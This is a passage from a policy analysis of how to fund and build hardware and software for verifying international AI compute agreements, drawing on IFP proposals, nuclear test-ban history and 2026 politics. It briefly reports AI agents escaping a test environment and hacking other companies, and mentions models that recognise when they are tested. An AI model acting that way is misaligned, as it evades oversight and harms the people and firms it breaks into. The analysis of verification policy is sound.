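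### No buyer before an agreement

A state would buy verification equipment once it had an agreement to verify, but it may refuse to sign one until the equipment works. A company that developed the equipment now would pay the full cost and might never sell any. Let C be the cost of development, p the chance of an agreement and V the company's profit if there is one. The investment pays only if

p × V > C

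If a company spends $30 million developing the devices and the chance of an agreement is 10%, its profit after an agreement would have to exceed $300 million to justify the investment. Two states might value a working agreement at far more than that, but the company would receive only what they paid for the devices.

If a missing buyer is the cause, the most neglected problems should be ones that arise only under a treaty. Baker and colleagues found this pattern among the research problems they listed, most of which were receiving little or no work in early 2025. Security researchers usually assume they can trust at least one of the chip designer, the manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user. A treaty verifier may face all four working together under a government's orders. There is no need to check that a chip matches its published design if you trust the designer, or to use external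 sensors if you trust the chip's own counters. Several computer security experts told Baker and colleagues that these scenarios differed from the threats they usually consider. Baker and colleagues chose the problems partly because they were neglected, so their list can't be used to measure how widespread neglect is, but it does support their explanation of which problems get left out.

An *advance market commitment* would address the missing buyer most directly. A funder promises to pay a fixed sum for a product that meets a published specification. A promise of $40 million would make a $30 million project worthwhile for any team with more than a 75% chance of success, whether or not a treaty followed. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) recommends such commitments for projects where researchers can define clear milestones, such as secure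 clusters that can handle large training runs. Verification fits this model imperfectly because it is hard to specify in advance what would count as resisting a hostile state.

IFP would instead pay for development through an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), led jointly by CAISI and industry. AIVEC would decide which facts about AI computing need to be verifiable and by when, then give grants and arrange access to hardware. Philanthropists could set it up alone, but IFP thinks government involvement would help bring rival AI companies together and identify what a future agreement would need to verify. Government involvement could also make other governments trust the results less, a risk IFP accepts for the sake of speed.

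AIVEC was still a proposal in August 2026. IFP also wants two US research agencies to start verification programmes. DARPA, which funds research for the military, would build complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would fund the underlying science. The NSF has already allocated $1.5 billion over ten years to its X-Labs initiative and could use that initiative for this work, so Congress would not need to approve new money.

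The two agencies already run a joint programme with CAISI, but it does not cover compute verification. DARPA's *AI Forge* gives university researchers access to large-scale computing and leading models. Its 15 research challenges concern understanding how models work, keeping them under control and protecting them from attack. One challenge calls for better evaluations, including for models that recognise when they are being tested, and another calls for cryptographic records of how an AI system was built and changed. Such records help an organisation check what it is running, but they do little to stop an owner from deceiving an inspector.

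This omission follows from the programme's mandate, since the White House asked for work in those three areas in its AI Action Plan. DARPA plans to update the challenges every six months, so it could add verification without starting a new programme. *AI Forge* also shows that the US government can get these agencies and leading AI companies to work together on research with no immediate commercial return, which is much of what AIVEC would require.

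### Expensive hardware

Researchers can rent an AI chip by the hour, but a cloud company will not let them open the server, replace its firmware or attach a probe to its power cables. So they need their own machines, which IFP says can cost up to several million dollars. IFP calls access to hardware a major bottleneck and proposes shared testbeds, with equipment donated by AI and cloud companies. Teams could use them to build devices, tamper with them and even break them.

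Sharing machines works best for experiments that leave them intact. If ten groups each need a $3 million rack for a tenth of the year, one shared rack saves $27 million. A group that wants to drill through an enclosure or extract a key from a chip may destroy what it tests, so it also needs a supply of expendable equipment. Older or partly faulty chips could serve for some of this work.

The cost of hardware explains only part of the undersupply. Much of the progress so far, including the power measurements on a single H200 and the simulation of a gateway device, needed little equipment. Other projects mainly need funding for a salary. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, an appeal for donations, describes a plan to prove facts about AI training, such as how many FLOP it used. The applicant's main worry is that secure methods will take too much compute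 to run and that lighter ones will be too easy to attack. A testbed would not resolve that, although it could help make a promising method faster.

Hardware is more of an obstacle when researchers need to test a method on many chips at once, for example by replaying part of a large training run. Testbeds at the prices IFP gives would be too small for that.

### Few attempts to break the designs

Attackers have repeatedly defeated Intel's SGX because millions of people own processors that contain it. The lack of attacks on treaty verification devices is partly due to the lack of prototypes, so offering money to attackers will achieve little until someone builds them.

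Some problems are ready for a simple prize, in which a funder publishes a goal and pays whoever reaches it. IFP suggests prizes for identifying what a data centre is doing from its power use and other readings, and for speeding up cryptographic proofs about AI models. The first task may be easy if the data centre's owner does nothing to hide its activity, so IFP would reward methods that still work when the owner cheats. US agencies already have legal authority to hold such competitions with private money.

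The ZPrize competitions are a precedent for the second. They awarded over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average gains ranged from 2.3-fold to 11.3-fold, with one category reaching 150-fold, and all the entries are open-source. An 11.3-fold gain would reduce zkLLM's overhead from about 2,000 times the original computation to about 180 times. ZPrize did not focus on AI models, though, and proofs for AI models might be harder to speed up.

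IFP also proposes a larger contest that would imitate an agreement between rivals:

1. AIVEC asks AI companies and governments what agreements they might want in future.
2. Teams from companies, national AI institutes and elsewhere submit designs for verification systems. Judges look for flaws on paper and select the best.
3. Each selected team receives a research budget and full control of a small cluster, drawing less than one megawatt, on which it must run real AI work.
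4. The teams make a series of mock agreements. One might allow inference but forbid training, while another might ban the use of a particular model.
5. Teams can install any verification devices they like on their own clusters, and on other teams' clusters by mutual consent.
6. A team wins a prize by breaking an agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team broke one.

The last rule gives every team a reason both to cheat and to improve its defences. It would need to include a penalty for false accusations, because otherwise a team could accuse all the others and collect whenever it happened to be right. If a correct accusation earns G points and a false one costs L, a team gains on average by accusing only when its confidence is above

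L ÷ (G + L)

If the reward for a correct accusation equals the penalty for a false one, a team should accuse a rival once it is more than 50% sure. If the penalty is nine times the reward, the threshold rises to 90%. The organisers could choose a penalty that reflects how certain a government would want to be before accusing another of breaking a treaty.

One megawatt can power about 700 H100s with their servers and cooling, and in 90 days those chips could perform roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a fifth of the EU's threshold, so the contest would test how well devices withstand attack but not whether they work on the largest training runs. IFP accepts that no contest can match what a major state would do to defeat a real treaty. A spy agency would also have little reason to reveal its best methods for a prize. Reviewing the designs on paper could catch some threats the contest would miss,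 such as blackmail of an employee or a flaw hidden in the hardware.

Lucid Computing and others are developing the contest idea, according to IFP, and Lucid's testbed already has a government-funded red team. So this proposal is further along than AIVEC, at least on a small scale. IFP would follow the contest with a pilot data centre that combines the best devices, to test whether they work together at a reasonable cost.

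### Skills in separate professions

Building a network tap that a rival state could trust requires people who understand data-centre networks, cryptography, chip security, machine learning and arms control. These people rarely work together, and few would say they belong to the same field. Kraprayoon proposes a fellowship to train new researchers in AI security and reliability, costing about $40 million a year including research grants. But fellowships take years to produce experienced engineers, and chip security is mostly learned on the job.

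Recruiting people who already have the rarest skills may be quicker than teaching those skills to others. According to 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI security*, security professionals can learn about AI more easily than others can learn security. Baker and colleagues likewise expect experience in computer security research to be especially useful. Spending a few months teaching chip engineers how AI training works may therefore achieve more than spending several years teaching AI researchers how to secure a chip.

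A dedicated organisation could employ all these specialists together. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran a grant round for work aimed at showing that FlexHEGs, the programmable enclosures for AI chips, were feasible (*SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)*, 2024). Longview Philanthropy went further in 2025 and looked for founders with industry experience of complex, secure hardware to start a *focused research organisation*, a nonprofit set up to reach one technical goal by a deadline.

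It is unclear whether anyone founded the organisation. Nobody had manufactured a FlexHEG as of April 2026, according to Ansari's survey, and in August IFP was still recommending an essay as a vision of what a verification organisation might look like. In that essay, IFP proposes a three-year programme, costing around $30 million, to build a prototype that works in a realistic environment. Chip companies would then turn it into a product. Longview's starting grant of $2 million to $10 million would have covered 7% to 33% of the programme's cost. The founders would have needed to raise the rest while building the device, which may have put off engineers with secure jobs in industry.

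Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* funds people rather than a specific design. It pays individuals or teams of up to three roughly their current salaries for six months to two years while they study a problem and develop a plan. Ideally, they then start an organisation that can grow to $10 million or more. "Secure compute verification" is one of six problems for the first group.

The application deadline was 16 June 2026, and Coefficient Giving expects most participants to need about a year, so the first full proposals will probably come no earlier than the second half of 2027, and working devices later still. The incubator does not guarantee further funding, and its participants could all choose from the other five problems. But it lets engineers leave their jobs before they have a detailed plan, which Longview's call did not.

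### What commerce and AI may supply without grants

Commercial customers already pay for some of the same technology. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists products from AMD, Intel, IBM, Arm, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, promotes confidential computing as a defence against the theft of AI models. Anthropic has published design principles for serving models using confidential computing, to protect the customer's data and the model's weights.

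Customers also have reason to want proof of which model produced an answer. A company that pays for an expensive model could receive answers from a cheaper one without noticing. Customers of an open-weight model can run the same weights elsewhere and compare the results, but customers of a closed model have to trust the supplier. Such proofs also help a developer detect tampering by its own employees, as *AViD Workshop 2026* notes, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to build the prototype it has promised. *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk about a tool that keeps cryptographic records of how a model was trained and tested, puts the computing overhead at only 10%.

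IFP compares this market to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers were reluctant to pay because only sellers knew how far a car had travelled. The comparison suggests that AI companies will want trustworthy meters once customers demand them. IFP still expects the market to move too slowly, because no company has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives, and much of the world's AI hardware will be installed over the next few years.

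AI could also make up for the shortage of researchers. In one open-ended AI safety project that IFP cites, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% over a similar period of five to seven days. Much verification work involves writing software with a measurable goal, such as detecting hidden training in a recording of power use, so AI agents should be able to do much of it.

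*Formal verification* is another promising use. It means proving mathematically that a program or circuit does exactly what its specification allows. This used to take experts so long that few projects did it. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed at the workshop how easier proofs could eliminate many flaws in software and hardware. A small team with good AI tools might be able to prove that a network tap sends out only its hashes. Both states could then check the proof with their own software, without trusting whoever wrote it.

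AI would also change which staff the field needs. Suppose a device requires W person-months of software and design work, done by n engineers whom AI makes a times as productive. Manufacturing and physical testing take a further F months, regardless of staff. The total time is

W ÷ (n × a) + F

The table uses invented figures of 216 person-months for W and 18 months for F.

| | 12 engineers | 24 engineers |
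|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 36 months | 27 months |
| AI makes them ten times as productive | 19.8 months | 18.9 months |

Doubling the staff saves nine months without AI but less than one month with it, because almost all the remaining time then goes on manufacturing and testing. Grants for more programmers are therefore likely to lose value as AI improves, while grants for workshops, test equipment and people who can use them keep theirs. AI might also shorten the physical work, for example by catching a design error that would otherwise require a second round of manufacturing.

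AI could save inspectors' time as well. Baker and colleagues compare three ways to analyse a prover's records. Software with fixed rules requires its designers to anticipate every trick. Human auditors can follow up on suspicions, but they remember the secrets they see. An AI auditor could investigate as a person would and then have its memory erased, though the prover might find inputs that mislead it. If AI auditors were used, people would need to keep looking for such inputs.

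The same technology helps attackers. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic reported in early 2026 that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. A defender can use such a model to fix a device before installing it, but a state could use a stronger, unreleased model to search the same device for remaining flaws. Faster AI progress may also bring forward the date by which governments want the tools, which would cancel some of the time saved.

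### What the market leaves out

Commercial confidential computing offers little protection against a state that owns the data centre. Baker and colleagues note that companies are improving hardware security, but arguably not to the level a treaty would require. Companies have little reason to spend much more, since few customers would pay to protect a rented chip from a state laboratory.

Unlike a bank, which can choose a supplier it trusts, rival states have to agree on the same evidence. Publishing designs would help both sides examine them, which is why IFP wants its programme to work in the open. A cheat could also use published designs to find what to attack, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some details secret. However, China has few people to examine the designs, and participants at the 2026 meeting in Berkeley found essentially no Chinese community working on verification for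 AI treaties. Spending more in the United States would not change that, and devices that only Americans had tested might not persuade Beijing.

Much of the missing work is physical. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes requires purpose-built devices in the data centres. AI can help design these devices, but people still have to manufacture them, install them and test them for overheating. A mathematical proof about the design cannot rule out a malicious change in the factory.

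Field trials are missing too. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the parties must learn what usually causes false alarms before they rely on a system. A commercial supplier can apologise for a false alarm and replace the faulty part, but rival states would want months of records from ordinary data centres showing how often equipment fails when no one is cheating.

Commercial demand weakens the case for grants more in some areas than in others. Companies will probably pay for proof of which model is running when the parties involved trust the chip maker. Donors could leave most of that work to companies and concentrate on tamper-resistant enclosures, equipment that two rivals can both inspect, and trials in working data centres.

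### Which input is scarcest now

Funders' statements suggest a shortage of people who can lead a hardware project. Longview Philanthropy was offering money to founders it had not yet found, and Coefficient Giving writes that some important problems "still need ownership". It adds that most people working on catastrophic risks from AI lack the necessary security experience. Chaver, a member of its staff, reached a similar view in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, a personal investigation that she describes as fairly shallow. She considers secure compute verification neglected and in need of cybersecurity skills.

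Funders may overstate this shortage, because they often see weak applications but rarely see the people who didn't apply because they lacked money. Hiring notices are a useful check. Those from Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND in mid-2026 suggest that each had money for more staff than it employed. This is modest evidence, since growing organisations usually have vacancies and a notice does not show how long a post stays empty.

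Money is still short in some places. The researcher who appealed for donations on Manifund had received about $60,000 from Coefficient Giving for other work, but still needed funding for this project. A $30 million programme or a test cluster costs more than Longview's entire 2025 call. The field can probably use small grants to individuals immediately, and large sums once it has people to lead the projects. If the incubator's participants produce good $10 million plans and donors turn them down, money will have become the main constraint.

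The list of research problems from Baker and colleagues helps show where extra staff would save time. The table groups the main technical tasks and includes their call for attempts to defeat the finished designs. The staffing judgements are estimates based on what each task involves.

| Task | Would more staff speed it up? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Software that checks network traffic or program code against a declaration | Yes, and so would AI | Realistic records from large clusters |
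| Predicting how efficiently a declared workload should run and how much power it should use | Yes, and so would AI | Measurements that AI companies may already have |
| Checking that a scanned chip matches its published design | Partly | Design files and access to scanning equipment |
| Network taps and power sensors | At first | Parts, manufacturing and permission to install them |
| Tamper-proof server enclosures | At first | Servers to destroy and long physical tests |
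| Small clusters that both sides can secure | Partly | Construction and agreement between the parties |
| New security features in leading chips | Only during design | Chip companies' cooperation and production schedules |
| Attempts to defeat the finished system | Only with highly skilled attackers | A working prototype |

New staff are best used on software tasks today, although AI may soon do much of this work. Chip features are the clearest case of a fixed schedule, because they take years to spread through data centres after companies have developed them, and a donor cannot shorten that period by hiring researchers. States could add taps and sensors to existing buildings, which avoids part of this delay and is a good reason to fund them first.

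Baker and colleagues recommend developing and piloting the devices, then having world-class experts attack them before anyone manufactures them in quantity. This avoids wasting the time of spy agencies and chip factories on immature designs. But it leaves the slowest step until last, and IFP thinks the matter is urgent enough to pursue several approaches in parallel. Funders could reconcile the two by paying for a few dozen taps and enclosures now, while the designs are still changing. A red team would probably make some of them obsolete, at a cost of perhaps a few million dollars, but engineers would find out which parts are hard to obtain and how often equipment fails without tampering, which they cannot learn from a simulation.

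## Whether governments need the tools and would use them

Funding network taps and tamper-proof enclosures achieves little if governments can enforce their rules without these tools or never adopt rules that need checking.

### Rules within one country

A government can demand records from its own AI companies, send in auditors, question staff under oath and prosecute anyone who lies. IFP thinks this kind of domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology. China already requires companies to register and test their models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world.

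Heavy penalties can partly make up for weak detection. Suppose a company gains G by breaking a rule, and auditors catch it with probability p. On average, the company loses by breaking the rule if

p × penalty > G

If auditors catch one violation in five and a developer gains $1 billion from each, the penalty has to exceed $5 billion to deter violations. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for developers of general-purpose models, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, which is unlikely to deter a large developer. But legislators could raise these amounts, or threaten executives with prison, much sooner than engineers could finish a new device. The domestic case for compute verification is therefore weak. The case for evaluations is stronger, because a regulator who wants to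 know what a model can do has to test it, however high the fines are.

A country could also slow down its own companies without any agreement. *America First* asks whether the United States could do this, on the grounds that only American companies can produce a frontier model. IFP estimates that the United States leads China by about eight months, and that tighter chip controls and better protection against copying and theft might extend the lead to over two years. The United States could use that lead to slow down, but China would have to slow down too if the United States wanted to keep its lead or continue the slowdown after the lead ran out.

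### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

No court can fine a rival state, but its workers may reveal what it is doing. The sampling formula for data-centre checks also applies to whistleblowers. If 300 people know about a violation, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 95%. But a state could choose 30 especially loyal people, watch them closely and threaten their families. If this cut each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%, the chance of any report would fall to 3%. Their decisions are also not independent, since fear of the same police may silence them all. AI further reduces the number of people who know, because a project needs fewer engineers when AI agents write most of its code. Whistleblowing may therefore become less reliable as secret projects become more dangerous.

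Interviewers can look for contradictions between several employees' accounts, though accomplices can rehearse their answers. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them. An agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence of a violation, as nuclear inspectors already do.

Intelligence agencies can gather evidence about another country's compute without its permission. IFP expects them to play a large part in any agreement that comes before the new tools are ready, and wants US agencies to track foreign compute much as they track nuclear material. Intelligence agencies may find a hidden data centre from intercepted messages or satellite images, but learning what its chips are computing is harder. They may also be unable to publish their evidence without exposing a source, and other countries may not believe an accusation if they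 can't see the evidence.

These methods could expose a large secret project, but they are poorly suited to checking detailed terms, such as a rule that a data centre may serve customers but not train models. IFP concludes that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. A shutdown is comparatively easy to check, but it also stops all lawful work at those sites.

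### Inspectors inside AI companies

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that governments should use inspections even though they would be intrusive. It proposes that the United States and China each have inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The companies already keep most of these records. Inspectors could search them with AI systems, question staff and walk through the data centres. To find hidden projects, they would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips each country had declared.

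Such inspectors could enforce rules that no current device can check, such as a ban on AI systems doing research on their own, or limits on the skills a company trains into a model. But they would depend heavily on records that the company, or the government behind it, controls. A state could show them an ordinary company while a military project continued elsewhere. Sales records would help inspectors track new chips more than chips that smugglers have already moved.

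The essay responds to worries about trade secrets by arguing that states can steal them anyway, by hacking companies or bribing staff. IFP agrees that well-resourced states can currently steal model weights. But the leading country still has more to lose from open access than the follower. In September, Trump told reporters "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

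A simple model shows when better tools would matter. A government that fears its rival will cheat should accept an agreement only if the benefit, B, exceeds the expected cost:

B > L + (1 − p) × H

L is the value of the secrets a government loses to inspectors, p is the chance of catching the rival in time, and H is the harm if the rival cheats undetected. The table uses invented values, with H set at 20.

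| Method | L | p | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies alone | 0 | 50% | 10 |
| Inspectors inside companies | 8 | 95% | 9 |
| Mature devices and a few inspectors | 1 | 90% | 3 |

New devices change a government's decision only if it values the agreement at between 3 and 9. Above 9 it would sign without them, and below 3 it would refuse even with them. An AI Frontiers essay predicts that a crisis will make both governments want an agreement badly enough to accept inspectors. The essay still proposes using the time gained to develop more sophisticated verification, so it disputes when governments need the tools more than whether the tools are useful.

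### What came first in nuclear arms control

Advocates of verification research often cite nuclear testing. IFP and Amodo both present Project Vela, a US programme to detect nuclear explosions, as a model for AI. Amodo also cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites.

Vela began after governments had started negotiating. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed on a design for a worldwide network of monitoring stations. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a complete test ban that October. New American data then suggested that underground explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the scientists had assumed. In 1959 DARPA, then called ARPA, started Vela to work on the problem. It developed seismometers to detect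 underground tests, and ground instruments and satellites to detect tests at high altitude and in space. Government funding for seismology grew many times over and paid for about 120 standard stations around the world.

This work did not lead to a complete ban. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had given both governments a strong reason to reach some agreement. They settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor without entering each other's territory, and left underground testing legal. They signed the treaty with Britain on 5 August 1963. The first Vela satellites were launched on 17 October, a week after it took effect.

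Verification had a clearer effect on a later treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate did not ratify the treaty, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. At a summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to try out their methods together. In August and September 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. In one method, scientists estimated the size of the explosion from how fast its shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb.

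The experiment helped negotiators agree on new verification rules in June 1990. The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0 that September, and it took effect in December, 16 years after the two leaders signed it. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October.

In both cases, political will came before the decisive technical work. Technology then influenced how much the treaties covered and whether legislators would ratify them. Private funders who want to start earlier also have a precedent. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismometers near the Soviet test site, two years before the official experiment. This showed that Moscow would let American scientists monitor from its territory, which laboratory work could not have shown.

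Good verification tools are not always enough to bring a treaty into force. Governments concluded a complete nuclear test ban in 1996, and its monitoring network has since detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The treaty has near-universal support and has established a global norm against testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT*. But it has not entered into force, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. States also sometimes sign agreements they cannot verify. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme.

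These cases suggest that having the tools ready could widen an AI agreement that leaders already wanted, or help it through a sceptical legislature. They give less reason to think that the tools would make leaders want an agreement. Participants in the 2026 meeting in Berkeley disagreed about this. On one side, the most common reason for not slowing down is the fear that a rival will keep racing, and verification would address that fear directly. The US vice-president, JD Vance, has raised this fear about China. On the other, governments currently seem to think they have more to gain than lose from faster AI, and verification alone may not change that.

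### Demand for the tools in 2026

The most visible request for tools came from employees of leading AI companies, who published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and later passed 1,300. The signatories argued that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

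A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is good evidence that many people who build AI think the world may need the option of slowing down, but weaker evidence of demand for any particular device. IFP notes that the signatories did not justify their claims in detail and many policies would satisfy their request.

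Anthropic's chief executive has linked restraint to verification more directly. Dario Amodei has said that he can imagine full restraint only in a world where truly reliable verification is possible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. The plan has three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes:

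1. Outside evaluators work inside each leading company and check that it does what it claims.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

The first step relies on people rather than new hardware. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Amodei considers a global pause agreement "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. His position therefore supports verification research mainly as preparation for an agreement that may never be reached.

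Neither government welcomed the September essay, in which Amodei also supported keeping restrictions on advanced chip sales to China. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the essay's warnings about China "fearmongering" and that a state newspaper described it as a Cold War playbook. Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy". Beijing's response also suggests that Chinese officials may be slow to accept tools such as location checks as neutral equipment for a treaty if they first encounter them as a way to enforce American export controls.

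The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). CBS News reported that Trump also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

In Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. No written statement from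 the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

Compute verification would be of little use for this agreement, because a record of what some chips computed does not show whether an officer considered the result before ordering a strike. In their public announcements, the two governments have committed to exchanging views and setting up an incident channel, but not to limiting training, declaring their data centres or admitting each other's inspectors. IFP has suggested that they use the dialogue to discuss which verification technologies they might accept. Such a discussion would take little effort, so their willingness to hold it would be a useful early sign of whether either side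 wants the tools.

### Possible harms

*Surveillance and concentrated power.* A government that can see what every large data centre is doing could learn about rivals, critics and foreign companies. If it can also switch chips off, it could punish them. It might also use a reliable system to enforce a bad rule, such as a pause that delays useful medical research. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to very large uses of compute and require several parties to approve any enforcement. Suppose three of five keyholders must agree before a chip shuts down, and each has an independent 10% chance of abusing its key. The chance that at least three would do so is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single keyholder. However, any three could also block a justified shutdown.

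Verification might also reduce concentrations of power. IFP worries that a leading company could use AI to develop models far stronger than those the public has, and keep them to itself. Outside checks on its data centres would make this harder to hide. Devices that only report on chips would provide much of this benefit without giving anyone the power to turn the chips off.

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that backdoors or kill switches would help hackers. He cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US government promoted in the 1990s and abandoned after researchers found flaws in it.

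The objection is strong for any feature that lets someone disable a chip remotely, because anyone who stole the key could disable it too. It is weaker for a signed report that the owner can read before sending, or for a network tap that both sides can take apart. Chinese buyers may also avoid chips with features they distrust. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could buy under licence, as it tried to develop its own. If Chinese buyers turn away from American chips, mechanisms inside those chips would cover a shrinking share of China's compute, which is another reason to prefer devices outside the chips.

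Any device that reads a data centre's traffic gives attackers a new target for stealing secrets. IFP acknowledges a trade-off between making a cluster fully verifiable and bringing it to Security Level 5, the highest in RAND's scheme. It adds that no commercial AI data centre is close to that level, so verification devices would not compromise existing security. That argument is fair for now, but it will weaken if companies improve their defences.

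Joint research could also leak secrets or help a rival build more dangerous AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares these risks across fields and finds that verification mechanisms may be a suitable area for cooperation. Seismologists could discuss how to detect explosions without explaining how to build bombs, and AI researchers could similarly test a network tap on a public model.

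*False confidence.* A weak system could persuade an honest country to slow down while its rival continued in secret. Before 1991, international inspectors checked the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq pursued a secret enrichment programme that they had not found. A government can work out how much a clean report should reassure it. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating, and the system catches 90% of cheats, a clean report should lower its estimate to about 2%:

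0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024

If the system catches only 20% of cheats, the same report should lower the estimate to only about 17%. Politicians may treat both reports as proof. Publishing the results of attempts to break the system would reduce that risk, as would building it early enough for officials to learn its limits before a crisis.

### Alignment and security research as rival uses of the money

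Even if governments would use the tools safely, donors might achieve more by funding alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. They could also fund information security, particularly protecting model weights from theft. Both can reduce risk without agreement between states.

Alignment and verification are partly complementary, because funding alignment increases the amount of research done each year, while funding verification might give researchers more years to do it. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. The Center for American Progress, another US think tank, likewise argues that research on controlling AI needs time more than chips, energy or capital, and that the United States and China could help create that time.

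A rough comparison is possible. About 600 people work in technical AI safety, according to the growth analysis. At the cost per employee in IFP's plan for CAISI, they would cost about $274 million a year. A grant of $30 million, the price of IFP's proposed prototype programme, would therefore pay for about 0.11 years of the field's present work. If the same grant raised the chance of a slowdown by d, and the slowdown lasted T years, verification would add more research time on average when

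d × T > 0.11

The value of d depends on several uncertain events. Suppose there is a 30% chance that both governments come to want an agreement in time, a 40% chance that they would then need the tools to reach one, and a 40% chance that this grant determines whether they have the tools. Multiplying these gives 4.8%, so the slowdown would have to last about 2.3 years for verification to be the better option. If the chance that governments want an agreement were 60%, about 1.1 years would be enough. About 1.1 years would also be enough if the safety field cost twice the estimate, which is plausible because the estimate leaves out most computing costs.

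This calculation treats a year of research during a slowdown as equal to a year of research now. The year during a slowdown would be worth more if researchers could study more capable models, and less if the slowdown also reduced their access to computing. The calculation also leaves out the harm from delaying AI's benefits. It is mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter most, and the least certain of these is political.

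Information security has a more predictable return. IFP cites a RAND estimate that a proof-of-concept data centre able to protect model weights from states would cost $37 million to $50 million, without needing a research breakthrough. A slowdown also depends partly on security, because a company that slows down gains less safety if a thief can take its best model and continue from there. But AI companies have a commercial reason to protect their weights, so a donor's money may replace some that they would have spent anyway. Work on tamper-proof enclosures can serve both purposes.

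Potential funders of verification must believe there is still time for devices that may take years to develop and install. If Amodei is right that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months, hardware programmes that start now will be too late for the first crisis. They could still help a longer agreement last.

Supporters of verification also have to believe that leaders could change their minds quickly but would still care enough about secrets to refuse open inspections. The first belief has some historical support, since governments signed the 1963 test ban less than ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The treaty covered only tests they were already willing to monitor from outside. If an AI crisis left a similar amount of time for negotiations, tools that engineers had not started to build would probably play no part in them.

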